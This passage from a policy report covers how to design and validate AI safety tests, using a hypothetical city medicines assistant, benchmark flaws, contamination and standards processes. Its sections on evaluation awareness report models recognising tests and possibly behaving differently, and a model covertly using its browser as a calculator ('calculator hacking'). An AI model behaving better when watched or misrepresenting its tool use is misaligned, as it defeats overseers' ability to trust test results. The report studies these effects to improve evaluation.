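Repeated runs of the same question are not independent, so a tester who is short of questions cannot make up the shortfall by asking each one ten times and counting ten trials. If the assistant gets a question about warfarin wrong, it will probably get it wrong again on the next run.

Suppose each question gets *m* runs, and any two runs of the same question have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average result is then 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent runs. With ten runs per question and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The zero-failure test would then need 299 × 3.7 runs, or roughly 1,107, which means asking 111 questions ten times each. If the correlation were 1, nine of every ten runs would add no information.

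The 3.7 is a planning figure, because it comes from a formula for averages, whereas the zero-failure test depends on the chance of seeing no failures. Under the beta-binomial, a common model of clustered results, about 700 runs would be enough. But nobody knows the correlation before the test, and asking 299 different questions once each avoids the problem.

Repeating a test is still useful for finding out how a system fails. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) with a 70% success rate might fail on the same 30% of tasks every time, or fail unpredictably on any of them. A developer can fix or block a known set of tasks that the agent fails, but can do much less about failures that could happen on any task. AI 800-3 illustrates the difference with a group of models that averaged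 about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were valid, but answered each table question more consistently from run to run.

NIST's draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton University researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability had barely improved. They call the findings preliminary, and newer models may do better. Their case for repetition is strongest for agents that act on their own, where testers may have only a few dozen realistic tasks. A question-answering service with plenty of questions available should pass or fail on one run of each, and a smaller set of repeats can help the developers diagnose problems.

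### Who should set the pass mark

A funder can use statistics to work out how to show that a failure rate is below 1%, but not to decide whether 1% is acceptable. Many standards prescribe only a procedure and leave the developer to decide what failure rate is acceptable.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. European standards bodies are drafting a harmonised standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) expect the standard to concentrate on procedure and leave the hard choices to developers and, in the end, to enforcement agencies. Standards committees usually avoid questions of value, and scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses.

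The paper's main example is an app that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles. An app could advertise 99.8% accuracy and be useless, because melanoma is so rare that calling every mole harmless would score about as well. A better test separately measures recall, the share of melanomas that the app catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are real. Raising one often lowers the other. Deciding how many healthy people to alarm to catch one more cancer is a judgement about harm, even if the developer makes it by setting the weights of a combined score. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that developers report the measures separately, so that outsiders can see the trade-off they made.

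There is a good case against a single pass mark for all high-risk AI, because the acceptable error rate depends on the use. A 1% error rate might be excellent for spotting melanoma but appalling for sending people to prison. A fixed pass mark can also block a flawed system that would still be better than what people have now. For example, a patient who can't reach a pharmacist at midnight may guess without such a system.

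But leaving the level to the developer gives the judgement to the party that has paid for the system and wants to release it. A developer could follow every step, find that 5% of answers are dangerous and write a well-documented explanation of why 5% is appropriate. The assessor would then have no agreed level to point to and would have to argue about values with a company that knows the system far better. Fixed levels also help developers, who can find out what they must achieve before they spend the money.

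Other industries set pass marks according to the consequences of failure. The Princeton University researchers note that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets for specific categories of consequence before they enter service. They also argue that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. Both points suggest that a pass mark should depend on the use and the severity of harm rather than on the technology.

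Much of the disagreement is therefore about how broad a standard is. A standard that covers everything from exam marking to surgery can't sensibly set one error rate, but a grant for one medicines assistant in one city can, because the use, the users and the worst outcomes are known. The funder should take the test procedure from the general standard and write the pass mark into the award. If it lacks the expertise to choose a pass mark, it can ask the applicant to propose one with reasons, and approve or change it before testing begins. It shouldn't let the grantee choose the pass mark after seeing the score.

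A relative pass mark, such as "no more dangerous than the city's pharmacists", is attractive but hard to test, because testers must also measure the pharmacists on the same questions, with a sample large enough for a reliable comparison. If the pharmacists give dangerous advice in 0.3% of cases, a sample of 300 answers would contain about one dangerous answer, and could easily contain none.

### The plan for the medicines assistant

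In the hypothetical grant, the funder sets the limit for dangerous advice at 1% and requires 95% confidence that the system meets it. "Dangerous" means that a patient who followed the advice could end up in hospital. Each trial is a short conversation in which the tester asks a question and then pushes the system once to say yes.

| Test | Material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines advice in English | 628 messages, drawn at random from those that patients sent to the city's pharmacists last year | At most 2 dangerous answers |
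| Medicines advice in Spanish | 628 messages, drawn in the same way | At most 2 dangerous answers |
| Urgent care | 628 different descriptions of emergencies, written by nurses, half of them in Spanish | At most 2 failures to send the patient to emergency help |
| Adversarial testing | 80 hours of attempts by two pharmacists and a security specialist | The department fixes every dangerous fault they find |
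| Safeguards | 50 drugs missing from a copy of the database, the pharmacist's line switched off, a screen reader in use | No guesses about missing drugs, no dead ends, no unread warnings |
| Privacy | Test accounts with invented prescriptions | No details from one account appear in another |

Spanish has its own full sample because a system could do well overall but badly in Spanish. If only 100 of the messages were in Spanish, finding no failures among them would show only that the failure rate in Spanish was below about 3%.

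Adversarial, safeguard and privacy tests come first, because they lead to repairs. The department then freezes the system, records the version and runs the three large tests, using messages the developers have never seen. Two pharmacists grade each conversation separately, and a third settles disagreements.

Two more rules cover problems that a count of dangerous answers would not show. The assistant must give a usable answer to at least 80% of the medicines questions, since it could otherwise pass by referring everyone to a pharmacist. It also fails if any single answer could kill the patient, whatever its other scores. If no such answer appears in all 1,884 conversations, the department can say with 95% confidence that the rate for that mix of questions is below 0.16%. An assistant that gives one such answer in 10,000 would fail this rule about 17% of the time, which seems acceptable when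 the error is irreversible.

Grading costs $15 per conversation, or $28,260 in all. That leaves $31,740 of the $60,000 for collecting the questions, running the other tests and writing the report. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require at least 2,995 conversations in each of the three large tests and $134,775 for grading alone. The 1% limit therefore partly reflects how large a test the budget can cover. If patients ask 10,000 such questions a year, an assistant just inside the limit would answer almost 100 of them with dangerous advice. A funder who finds that unacceptable has to pay for a larger test or restrict the assistant to a narrower set of questions.

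The department also has to pass three large tests. If the true failure rate is 0.2% on each, the department has about a 65% chance of meeting all three limits. At 0.1%, the chance rises to about 92%, so the developers should aim for 0.1% even though the limit is 1%. They would be wise to rehearse on a few hundred separate questions first, because a second full round would need new questions, and grading it would use up nearly all the money left after the first.

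## Checking that a test measures what it claims to measure

The calculation behind the department's 628 conversations applies only if the test is sound. If the sampled messages don't resemble what patients will type, or the pharmacists overlook some dangerous answers, the assistant can meet every limit and still hurt people. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The score doesn't reveal it, so testers have to check it separately.

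Many test makers skip this step. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and had 29 experts review the 445 language-model benchmarks that met their criteria. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers (78.2%) defined the property they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". The review covers academic benchmarks up to 2024, not tests that developers build for a release decision. The reviewers also had to use judgement in classifying papers, and when two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain as a result,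 but the overall pattern is clear enough.

### Real use and repeatable scores

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% relied partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is easy to get. To illustrate the harm, Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark built from a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

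The department's sample of real messages is much better than that, but patients wrote those messages to pharmacists. Patients may write differently to a chatbot, or leave out details that a pharmacist would have asked about. The department can check this with a mock-up of the web page that collects questions and passes them to a pharmacist, so that no patient gets an answer from an untested assistant.

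A sound test should also give roughly the same result when nothing important has changed. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave open models identical harmless prompts more than once, and the results differed by only 0.14 percentage points on average. In a separate experiment, models had to judge whether they were under their developers' oversight, and neutral paraphrases of the questions significantly lowered the accuracy of 13 of the 36 models. A tester who only reruns the same questions can therefore get stable scores that depend on how the questions happen to be worded.

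### When the grader is wrong

The choice of grader can change a test's result as much as the choice of questions. Nayan and colleagues sent harmful requests to 35 open models, first as written and then with four different framings, such as a statement that the situation was hypothetical. They compared each framing with the original requests for each model, which gave 140 comparisons. When a program graded the answers by looking for keywords, the rate at which the model complied changed significantly in only one comparison. When a language model graded them, it changed significantly in 21. A team that had used only the keyword grader would have concluded that framing hardly matters.

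A language model can be a bad grader too, so testers need to compare any automated grader with experts on the same answers, though the experts also make mistakes. For the medicines assistant, the worst mistake is to miss a dangerous answer, so the sample has to be large enough to show how often this happens.

Suppose the grader misses 20% of dangerous answers and so catches 80%. If 1% of answers are truly dangerous, the grader will flag 0.8% of them. To show that the true rate is below 1%, testers must now show that the flagged rate is below 0.8%. In the zero-failure test, this changes the number of clean trials to

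*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.008) = 372.97

The test therefore needs 373 trials instead of 299. The department's version, which allows two failures, needs 785 conversations instead of 628. The three large tests together need 471 more conversations, which would cost $7,065 at $15 each. If the department ran only 628 conversations per test, it could claim only that the true rate was below 1.25%.

To learn how often its graders miss dangerous answers, the department can have a pharmacist write 100 such answers and hide them among the rehearsal conversations. If the panel misses 20, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 28%, in which case the zero-failure test would need 415 trials. This method probably underestimates the miss rate slightly, since graders who keep finding dangerous answers may stay more alert than they would in a real test with hardly any.

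If each of the department's three pharmacists missed 20% of errors independently, the panel would miss only about 10%. But they may well overlook the same subtle errors, so the department should measure the panel's miss rate rather than calculate it from the individual rates. More trials won't help with a danger that none of the graders knows about, such as a newly discovered interaction between two drugs, because they would miss it every time.

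False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the panel wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe answers, a flawless assistant would fail a 628-conversation test about 61% of the time. Someone should therefore recheck every flagged answer before it counts as a failure.

### Flawed and leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified shows that a widely used test can have serious faults for a long time. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report in an open-source software project. The model writes a fix, and automated tests hidden from the model check whether it works. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each problem to remove faulty ones. Developers routinely reported scores on it when they released models.

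In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* withdrew the company's support for the benchmark. OpenAI staff had selected 138 problems that one of its models didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found material flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests rejected correct fixes because they required details that the problem description left out, such as a particular function name. The audit concentrated on problems that models often failed, so 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the flawed problems alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, which left little room for honest improvement on the best published score of 80.9%.

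OpenAI also looked for contamination, the leaking of test questions or answers into training data. It probed one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some of the tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem description. Higher scores had therefore come to reflect exposure to the test as well as skill. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which tracks results on the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed".

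OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but later retracted that advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken. Software agents with a human supervisor identified 27.4% as broken, and a separate group of engineers, five to a task, identified 34.1%. The best model had scored 80.3%, which is more than the share of sound tasks, so it must have passed some broken ones, perhaps because some tests were too weak to catch an incomplete fix.

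A funder that required a minimum score on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 would have been relying on a discredited benchmark by March, and if it had then switched to the recommended replacement, it would have had to switch again.

Secret questions are the usual remedy for contamination. On July 24, NIST (2026) published the road map for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform built on this idea. Organisations give NIST an unpublished dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with their uncertainty. AITE launched with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in video, and results from one model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests, but will accept very few in the first phase. Participation is voluntary. NIST also warns in its *FAQs* that results on these tasks shouldn't be expected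 to carry over to new data and tasks. AITE is a good example of how to run a secret test, but a city can't yet use it to approve a medicines assistant.

Some developers are unwilling to share their models, and some evaluators their test questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to run tests without sharing either. Google placed a small Gemini model in a sealed computing environment, where outside evaluators could test it without seeing its weights or revealing their questions to Google. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the responses were also hidden from Google, and two evaluators used the system in turn. So far this is a pilot with one model.

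Keeping a test secret makes its faults harder to find. Outsiders could find the faults in SWE-benchVerified because they could read the problems, and a secret test may contain equally bad questions. An evaluator can reduce this risk by letting independent experts inspect the questions in confidence and by publishing old questions once it has replaced them. The invented department can keep its test secret more easily because its patients' messages were never public. It still needs a written promise from the model's supplier not to keep the test conversations or train on them.

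### Models that recognise a test

Even a model that has never seen the questions may be able to tell that they are part of a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did better than its predecessors.

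*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) found a sharper contrast. GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It seemed to rely largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in one, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. When Nayan and colleagues told models that a grader would assess the response, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2%. Telling the models that the situation was real reduced compliance slightly more, to 12.2%. Perhaps any serious framing makes these models more cautious, whether or not it mentions a test.

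*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found a larger gap. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. This correlation doesn't show that suspicion made the model safer, because the most blatant hazards may both look like tests and be the easiest to refuse. In one episode, the model identified the scene as a simulated test in its reasoning but still carried out the hazardous instruction.

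The effect can undermine a safety claim even if it is small or inconsistent, because an evaluator usually can't tell how much of a good result it explains. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned (pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

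Testers can make tests more like real use and then measure whether they succeeded. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions being tested during safety evaluations and during real use. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. In those tests, the model sometimes pointed out what the user was trying to do, which may be a good thing. However, a model's not mentioning a test is weak evidence that it hasn't detected one. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that policymakers also strengthen safeguards after release, so that less depends on the test.

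The problem is probably smaller for the medicines assistant than for a test of dangerous abilities, because the questions are real messages about ordinary matters. The department should still send the questions through the same web page that patients will use, with the same instructions to the model.

### Planted faults and trivial solutions

A safety test that every system passes may be working well or may be unable to detect faults, so testers should try it on a system they know to be bad. Williams and colleagues did something close to this by running their pre-release audit retrospectively on GPT-5.1. That model had a fault they call calculator hacking, in which it used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for information. They found that the audit would have detected the fault, but they call this limited evidence because it concerns only one, fairly common fault.

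Besides planting faults to check whether bad systems fail a test, testers need to know whether useless systems can pass it. For example, researchers quoted by FAS said the metrics in the National Institute of Justice's contest to forecast reoffending rewarded "trivial solutions".

A sensible-looking metric can reward a useless system. Suppose 30% of released prisoners reoffend within a year, and a contest rewards overall accuracy and equal false alarm rates across racial groups. An entry that predicts nobody will reoffend is right 70% of the time. It also gets full marks for fairness because it raises no false alarms in any group, yet it is useless to a parole officer. Entrants who submit it have followed the rules, and the funder is at fault for not testing trivial entries on its own metric before announcing the prize.

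### A second laboratory

Replication, in which a second team independently repeats a test, is most informative when that team changes something that shouldn't matter. Li and colleagues re-examined an earlier team's method for measuring evaluation awareness and found two sources of bias. First, the earlier team had chosen its prompts because they worked well on one model, and those prompts worked poorly on some others. Second, the real conversations came from several models, and which model wrote a conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none.

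Nayan and colleagues separated a prompt's format from its purpose by writing some real-use prompts in the style of a benchmark and some test prompts in a casual style. The best open model's score dropped from 0.714 on the standard test to 0.622 on this version, and some models that had done well fell to about chance. For those models, the standard test had in large part measured the ability to spot a format, which rerunning the original code would not have revealed.

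For a test with a pass mark, the two laboratories will learn more by grading the same conversations separately and discussing each disagreement than by comparing their totals. If an assistant's true failure rate is 0.5%, one laboratory could easily find one dangerous answer in 628 conversations and the other find five, just by chance.

Government institutes have begun to do this kind of work together. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* announced results from exercises involving ten countries. The second exercise covered testing in different languages, and the third covered agents. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the highest safety pass rate in any language in the agent exercise was about 57% for one model and 35% for another. Pass rates in an earlier exercise on conversation had reached about 99%. The comparison is only rough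 because the models, topics and amounts of data differed, but a funder shouldn't assume that a model which chats safely will also act safely. The institutes also examined the quality of the language models they used as graders.

Two institutes can also assess one model together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the two institutes jointly tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026. A city can't expect that level of attention for its medicines assistant, but a university's pharmacy school could act as the second laboratory.

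### Comparing the prediction with what happens

The most direct check is to compare what testers predicted with what users experienced after release. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the rate of bad replies to forecast how often the model would produce them after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

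For types of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. A conventional test, made of prompts that had caused trouble before, did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. Hard cases, like the attacks in red teaming, are a poor basis for estimating everyday risk.

For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model. The worst forecast put calculator hacking at 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main cause appears to have been a mismatch between the test environment and the live service. The method will also usually miss very rare failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million.

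OpenAI has far more data than a grantee, but outsiders can make rougher forecasts from public data. Forecasts based on an older public collection of chats were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's private data. A health department needs to do this only on a small scale. It writes down the failure rate it expects before launch, grades a random sample of real conversations after launch by the same rules, and compares the two rates.

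Besides hiding dangerous answers among the rehearsal conversations, the invented department adds these checks:

| Check | What the department does | Sign of a faulty test |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Pharmacists reword 50 rehearsal messages without changing the meaning | Verdicts change |
| Known-bad system | Testers put 100 messages to a copy told to agree with whatever the patient proposes | The panel flags nothing |
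| Trivial solution | Testers put 50 messages to a program that only pastes in the official leaflet | The panel counts most of its replies as usable answers |
| Second laboratory | A pharmacy school grades the 100 planted answers, mixed with 100 ordinary ones | It catches many that the panel missed |
| Prediction | The panel grades 300 real conversations in the first month after launch | The failure rate is far above the forecast |

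If 5% of the bad copy's answers are dangerous, the chance that 100 conversations contain none is 0.6%, so a clean result would suggest a fault in the test. At $15 a conversation, the checks before launch cost $7,500, including the planted answers. If the department also has to pay for the larger samples, it has $17,175 of the $60,000 left for the rehearsal, the other tests and the report.

### Whether the tests are ready to bind anyone

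A funder could reasonably conclude from this evidence that AI tests are too immature to be binding. Barely half of the reviewed benchmarks came with evidence of validity. The best-known coding test failed an audit, and so did its replacement. A binding score also gives grantees a reason to tailor their systems to the test, which tends to make a weak test weaker. If the test is wrong, the funder may block a good system or, worse, officially approve a dangerous one.

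A funding condition can require good methods and disclosure before it requires any particular score. A funder can insist that the grantee define the harm, sample from real use, check its graders, state the uncertainty and publish the failures, none of which requires a perfect benchmark. NIST's draft AI 200-2 fits this approach, since ANSI contrasts the draft's method with "one-size-fits-all tests". FAS recommends that funding notices require applicants to disclose their plans to use AI, with more detail where the risk is foreseeably high, and warns against burdening routine uses. A funder could also ask for a forecast of the failure rate, which takes little effort and can be checked later.

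But like any requirement that specifies only a test method, such a condition lets a grantee report a terrible result and launch the system anyway. Disclosure protects patients only if someone reads the report and has the power to act on it, and many funders lack both the staff and the expertise to do this.

The objection is strongest for broad properties such as "safety" or "alignment", where experts disagree about what they are measuring and the model may detect that it is being tested. For these, a funder should set requirements for method and disclosure but not yet for the score. The objection is much weaker for a narrow outcome that experts can recognise and count. Pharmacists can usually agree that doubling a dose of warfarin is dangerous, and a test for such advice can pass every pre-launch check in the department's table. A funder could therefore make a limit on that failure binding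 now.

The hypothetical grant therefore keeps its 1% limit and adds that the test must first pass its own checks. If the test fails them, the department delays the launch until it has repaired the test. Waiving the limit when a test fails its checks would give grantees a reason to build bad tests.

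## Taking a testing standard through a standards body

The invented department now has a test that works, but no other city has to use it. If the funder wants the same test for every medicines assistant, it can copy the text into each grant or take it to a standards body. Going through a standards body would take years, but it would expose the text to criticism from other countries and industries, give it an official number, and make someone responsible for keeping it up to date.

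### From proposal to publication at ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee called SC 42. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and had 48 more in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Those in development include parts of the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing.

The members of SC 42 are national standards bodies, such as DIN for Germany and ANSI for the United States. Individual experts write the text, and many of them work for companies that will have to follow it. Each country has one vote, regardless of size. Participating members must vote, while observing members mainly follow the work and comment.

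| Stage | What happens | Who decides | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body submits an outline and a case for the project | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote, with at least five offering experts | 12 weeks |
| Working draft | A small group of experts writes the text | The experts, by consensus | Often 6 to 12 months |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment and the experts revise | The committee, by consensus | 8 to 16 weeks a round, plus revision |
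| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment on a nearly finished text | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks, after up to 8 for translation |
| Final vote | National bodies vote again if the text has changed technically | The same majorities | About 8 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and IEC edit and sell the standard | Their central offices | A few weeks |

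The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines consensus as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important interest, so it doesn't require unanimity. A company can't block a clause just by saying it dislikes it, but a few countries that keep objecting for good technical reasons can delay a draft for months.

The limit on negative votes at the enquiry is often harder to meet than the two-thirds rule. If 30 participating members vote and no other country does, a result of 20 to 10 satisfies the two-thirds rule but exceeds the limit, because a third of the votes are negative. The draft needs at least 23 votes in favour to pass.

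Projects normally aim to finish within 18, 24 or 36 months of approval. If a national body proposed the medicines test in January 2027 and the project took 36 months, the standard would appear around spring 2030, after the two-year grant had ended. A technical specification is quicker because the committee can approve one by a two-thirds vote without the enquiry. It suits a field where methods are still changing, though fewer countries will have examined the text. A funder can't submit either document itself and would first have to persuade its national body to do so.

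### The European route

A European standard can acquire some legal force, whereas an ISO standard has none of its own. The process starts when the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, to write standards that cover particular legal requirements. For the AI Act, the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them.

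*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains how drafters turn a legal duty into clauses an assessor can check. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. An annex links the clauses to the legal provisions they support. National bodies then put the draft out for public enquiry and normally hold a formal vote.

The Commission reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A developer that follows the cited standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat it as complying with the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, a developer may instead rely on its own reading of the law, but it then has to defend that reading.

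The European Commission described its checklist for reviewing standards in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. A funder could apply the same criteria to any document it plans to include in a grant.

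### One standard, three years later

By October 2026 the Commission had cited only one standard for the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on July 12 and that the Commission cited it on October 14. During the three months between those dates, a developer could follow the standard but got no presumption of conformity from it.

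EN 18286 changes rather little for testing, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything". The standard covers only the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires of companies that provide high-risk AI.

The other standards are still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026. The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, is dated May 2026, and Germany's public enquiry on it closed on November 11. EN 18286 took about a year to get from enquiry to citation. At that pace, the risk management standard would be cited in mid-2027 or a little later, months before the first high-risk rules apply that December.

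The numbering of the draft standards is also unsettled. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe prEN 18229-2 as the planned standard on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, Portail Qualité listed that number as a standard on transparency, and its list of major drafts included none on accuracy in general. A grant that cited only the number "prEN 18229-2" to require accuracy and robustness could now require transparency instead.

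The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, so the committee's experts were drafting for a law that could still change. Two months before the April 2025 deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail, the scope and the way the standards fitted together. An amended request moved the deadline to August 2025, and the committee missed that too.

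The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management, and rejected it for Article 17 of the EU AI Act because its objective and concept of risk differ from the Act's. ISO's management standards deal with uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act covers harm to people's health, safety and rights.

AI testing is also hard to standardise. Bisconti and Galisai note that standardisation assumes stable methods that independent laboratories can apply with consistent results. AI outputs vary from run to run, and the tests are immature. They suggest that a standard should require the measured properties to stay stable when testers vary the conditions in a controlled way, rather than require identical outputs. Laboratories should also report how much results differ between runs and between machines. This approach seems right, and it would suit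 the medicines test, where the rate of dangerous answers matters much more than the wording of each one.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to get the standards out by the end of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small drafting group for six of the most delayed texts and said that any draft that passed the enquiry stage would skip the formal vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that the technical boards had already frozen most unrelated proposals. A new European standard for medicines assistants would therefore have had to wait.

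In May 2026, the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules, by 16 months for the main group of systems, partly because a private committee was late in writing the standards. Even if everyone acts in good faith, a company that would like the rules to come later has little reason to hurry the drafting. A funder can avoid this delay by not making its condition depend on a standard that doesn't exist yet.

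Developers can prepare in the meantime. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to assess a system that reads emotions from faces. The first version lacked the data to show whether it worked equally well for different groups. They added the data, rebuilt the system and improved its accuracy, and technical tests exposed faults that a document review could have missed. But the assessment covered only two of the catalogue's six dimensions, and passing it gave no presumption of conformity. Self-assessment like this is worth doing for the repairs it prompts, but it is weak proof of compliance because the same people built the system, ran the assessment and declared the result.

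### What NIST does instead

NIST researches measurement, publishes guidance and runs tests. It has no power to fine a company or keep a product off the market. ANSI, a private organisation, is the American member of ISO rather than NIST, and private bodies write most American standards.

NIST influences standards bodies by supplying them with text. In its "zero drafts" project, which began in 2025, NIST staff write an early version of a standard, collect public comments and offer the result to a standards body, which may change it or drop it. Testing and evaluation was among the first topics. A good zero draft could save the body's experts much of the time they usually spend on a working draft, although member countries still have to vote on the standard.

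The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies, where practical, instead of writing their own. But a funder doesn't have to wait for such a body and can include a NIST document in a grant. The text is free, but drafts such as AI 800-2 can change between the award and the test, so the funder should attach the version it has read.

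### Codes of practice and industry consortia

For the most advanced general-purpose models, the EU chose a quicker instrument, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with input from more than 1,400 stakeholders, and the Commission published the code in July 2025 after about a year's work. ICAEW, an accountants' professional body, gives these figures in *European Commission unveils AI code of practice* (2025). The experts had to consult stakeholders but didn't need national votes, which is probably the main reason they finished so fast.

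A code gives weaker legal protection than a harmonised standard. The Commission treats the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, according to the European Parliament briefing. As of October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested standards for general-purpose models. It wants to try out the code first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. A code can attract wide support. By the end of July, more than 180 organisations had signed a second code, on the Act's transparency rules, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

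Industry consortia can move at a similar speed. MLCommons, a group of companies and academics, began work on AI safety tests in October 2023. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a benchmark that covers 12 categories of hazard. A consortium can bring in the engineers who know the systems best, and it can publish whenever its members are ready. But the members include companies whose products will be tested, so a buyer has to judge whether they left out questions they expected their products to fail.

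| Route | Speed | Who takes part | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standard | 18 to 36 months after approval | Experts from national bodies, and countries vote | None until a law, contract or grant requires it |
| Harmonised European standard | 41 months from the first request to the first citation | As above, with public enquiries | Presumption of conformity |
| EU code of practice | About a year | Independent experts draft and stakeholders comment | Official endorsement, but no presumption |
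| NIST guidance | Drafts are usable at once, final texts take longer | Anyone can comment, and NIST decides | None until someone adopts it |
| Industry consortium | About 14 months for AILuminate | Mainly members | None until someone adopts it |
| US framework for advanced models | About two months | Government agencies, with talks with companies | Voluntary for developers |

Most of these routes lack legal authority, but that matters less than it seems for a grant, because the funder can make compliance a condition of the money. Scrutiny is harder for a funder to provide. Many readers will have looked for loopholes in a text that has been through an enquiry in 30 countries, while a funder may have only two staff members and a lawyer to check a standard it writes itself.

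### A test that nobody outside can read

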